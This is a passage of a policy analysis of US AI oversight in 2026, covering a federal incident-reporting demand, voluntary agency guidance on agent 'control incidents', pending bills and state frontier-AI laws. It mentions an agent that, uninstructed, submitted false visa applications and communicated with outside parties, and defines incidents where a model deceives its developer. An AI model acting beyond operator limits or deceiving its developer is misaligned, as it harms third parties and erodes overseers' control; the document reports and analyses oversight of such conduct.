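American officials can create a legal duty for private companies only through a statute, or through a regulation or order that a statute authorizes. A statement is not enough, so the October demand, judging by its text, had no legal force of its own. A state law on breaches of personal data, for example, might require a company to report a particular incident, but that duty would exist without the demand.

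The companies had not already accepted this obligation in the September accord, which is presumably the "memorandum of understanding" with the leading labs that the leaders' statement mentions. None of the accord's four layers requires a company to tell the government about an incident, and the leaders' demand applied to all AI companies, including those that never signed.

The strongest evidence that the duty was not a legal one is the government's own guidance. A week after the demand, three federal agencies published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026). It lists ten practices for companies that train or test powerful agents and describes them all as voluntary, including the ninth, "Notify Government". On October 20, the NSA (2026) said that the agencies "strongly encourage" organizations to adopt them. If the agencies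 had thought companies were legally required to notify the government, they would presumably have cited the requirement.

The guidance is more useful than the demand in that it defines what companies should look for. An "SI control incident" occurs when an agent, without being instructed to, takes significant actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. Actions caused by an attacker's hidden instructions do not count. The visa applications probably would count, since the guidance gives unauthorized communications with outside parties as an example. The guidance also covers near-misses, in which an incident was reasonably foreseeable or imminent but did not happen.

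Some of the practices seem to reflect lessons from the Hugging Face attack. Companies should restrict communication between agents to intended channels, limit agents' access to networks, and expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses often. They should also have a way to shut agents down quickly and a way for outside victims to report problems. But the agencies left severity scores for incidents for future work, so each company has to decide how serious an incident is.

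The force held its first official meeting on October 15. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) cites a White House account that the meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules. This is consistent with the "mandate" of October 9, which was a demand by the leaders that the meeting did not turn into a rule.

The demand could still influence companies. They had seen in June what could happen to a developer that refused an informal request, and the officials making this one had power over investigations and government contracts. This partly supports critics who expected the voluntary system to become binding. But those critics had worried about officials holding back new models, which a demand to report incidents does not do. The demand also went further than the framework, which reportedly has no process for reporting incidents publicly. The force told Anthropic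 that it expected "immediate and full transparency" toward the public. Three weeks later, the government refused to release any of the framework.

### The first 51 days

At the October 15 meeting the force adopted its charter, which began a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle the technology. Counted from that day, the period ends on February 12, 2027. Fifty-one days had passed by December 5.

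Officials divided up the work early. Clayton and Cairncross were to run a working group on the September accord. Michael was to build a reporting system that would give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The force also agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses; and "model control and accountability".

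None of this work seems to have produced a public result by early December. The agencies' guidance came out the day after the meeting, so they must have written most of it before the force had a charter. If Michael's system has rules about which incidents count and how quickly companies must report them, those rules could resolve some of the questions that the October statement left open. Companies would still be free to ignore the rules unless the government found legal authority for the system.

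Other official work was moving toward more guidance. On November 2, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a May 14 meeting of more than 400 people from government, industry and universities. NIST planned to update its advice on responding to cyber incidents, explore new resources for model developers and clarify who is responsible for what. NIST took almost six months to publish the findings, and at that pace the force will struggle to settle much larger questions by February.

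### Bills in Congress

Congress could give the government the authority that the framework and the October demand lack. Three proposals had attracted attention, but none had become law by early December.

The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act was a bipartisan draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat who criticized the framework's secrecy. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that the draft was circulating by the first week of June, when OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal system and Altman met congressional leaders. The bill seems to have remained a draft.

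By mid-September, OpenAI supported the Frontier Act. Rubio-Licht lists that support and the talks about a standards body among the signs that the industry was looking for new ways to be held accountable. Support from a company the bill would regulate can also be a reason to read the bill closely, since large developers can afford compliance costs that would hurt a startup.

Judging by its title, the AI Kill Switch Act is about the power to shut models down. The government improvised such a power in June by using export controls to take Anthropic's models offline. A statute could specify what evidence officials need, how long a shutdown can last and how a company can appeal, but it would be of little use against open-weight models. Companies can shut down their own agents without a law, as the October guidance recommends.

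The main argument for legislation is that it would last. The next president could revoke the June order as quickly as Trump revoked Biden's, and companies could withdraw from the September accord. A statute would be public and would bind companies that declined to sign anything. It could also give government testers a budget and companies a right to challenge the testers' decisions.

Nobody has explained what happens under the framework after a bad test result, and legislation would be especially useful for settling this. A law could let officials delay a release for a fixed period if they had specific evidence, subject to quick review by a judge. This would answer both the critics who want the tests to have consequences and those who want limits on officials.

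Opponents argue that a law would slow American companies, favor the biggest ones and go out of date. Letting an agency update the tests would largely meet the last objection. The strength of the other two depends on how many companies the law covers and how long it makes them wait. A harder objection to answer is that the government could abuse a power to block models, whether that power came from a statute or from an informal request. Congress could give the decision to an independent agency, although presidents have been gaining control over those too.

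Time was also short, because the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. Trump had resisted calls for new safety rules, so supporters would probably have to persuade him or find the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. The accord's reference to future laws may help them, since Trump and six of the industry's leaders signed the accord.

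### What the states require

The states moved faster. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, protects employees who report dangers, and gives developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for such reports, and the state has already opened registration, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

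Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The September accord also calls for its signers to have an outside auditor, but Illinois will require the audit by law.

| | Public or secret | Mandatory or voluntary | What triggers a duty | Penalties |
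|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal framework | Text withheld, tests classified | Voluntary | Nothing, though a developer may submit a model that could exceed the secret threshold | None in the June order |
| California SB 53 | Public | Mandatory since January 2026 | Training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, with further duties above $500 million in annual revenue; a critical safety incident | Up to $1 million per violation |
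| New York RAISE Act | Public | Mandatory from January 1, 2027 | Being a frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue; a critical safety incident | Up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Public | Mandatory from the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 | Being a large frontier developer | Amount not confirmed |

A company can tell from its revenue and computing records whether California's law applies to it, but not whether the NSA's threshold does. The fines are small for companies of this size, but a public finding that a developer had broken the law could drive away customers and lead to lawsuits.

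These laws do not replace the framework. California does not test models before release or require developers to get permission, and the other two laws seem to follow the same approach. None of the three is designed to give defenders early access to a model with powerful hacking abilities. If federal testing is weak, the state laws may reveal more about how developers manage risks, but the states will not run the missing tests.

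California's law covers part of what the framework misses. It requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risks from using frontier models internally. The summaries are not for the public, but they cover internal use, the stage at which the Hugging Face attack happened.

California's law defines a critical safety incident much more narrowly than the October guidance does. Examples include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. Twenty false visa applications would probably not qualify, and Anthropic would then have had no duty to report them to California. The federal officials who said that reporting was "not optional" had no evident way to enforce it.

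Congress could also override the state laws, known as preemption. Supporters of a national standard argue that because a model trained in one state is sold in all of them, developers should not have to follow different rules in each. That is a fair argument for a federal law that sets real duties, but a law could also remove the state rules and put little in their place. In May 2025, the House passed a budget bill with a moratorium on state AI regulation, but lawmakers later dropped the moratorium. Republicans tried that November to add preemption to a defense bill, according to LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* (2025), but failed. Unless Congress or a court intervenes, New York's reporting duties will begin six weeks before the Super Intelligence Force's 120 days run out.
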